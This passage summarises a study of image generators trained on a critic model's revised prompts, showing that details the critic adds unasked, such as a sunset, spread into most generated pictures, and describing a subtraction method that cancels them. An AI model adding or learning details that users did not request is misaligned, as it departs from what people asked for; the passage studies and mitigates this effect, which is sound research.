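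Training can also teach a generator to add details that nobody requested. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies generators that learn from a critic's written corrections, without a reward model. If a generator draws three monkeys for "four brown monkeys", the critic writes a revised prompt, and the generator learns to respond to the original prompt as it would to the revision. But the critic also adds other details to its revision, such as a mossy log at sunset, and the generator learns to include them too.

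To measure the effect, Li and colleagues told the critic to include a warm sunset in every revision. The share of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's pictures with a sunset rose from 2.2 percent to more than 80 percent within five rounds of training. When they also updated the model that provided the training signal after each round, the share reached 98 percent within two rounds. The users' prompts had not changed, and each picture could still be literally faithful to its prompt.

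Li and colleagues removed most of this habit with a subtraction like the one in CrossPairs. The critic writes one description with a gap in it and fills the gap twice, once with "four" and once with "three". The generator learns only from the difference between the two versions, so the log and the sunset, which appear in both, cancel out. Sunsets stayed below 4 percent of pictures, and the generator still became more accurate. But the method can correct only what the critic reports as an error. If the prompt says "a dog" and the picture shows two, the generator will learn to draw one only if the critic marks the second dog as a mistake.
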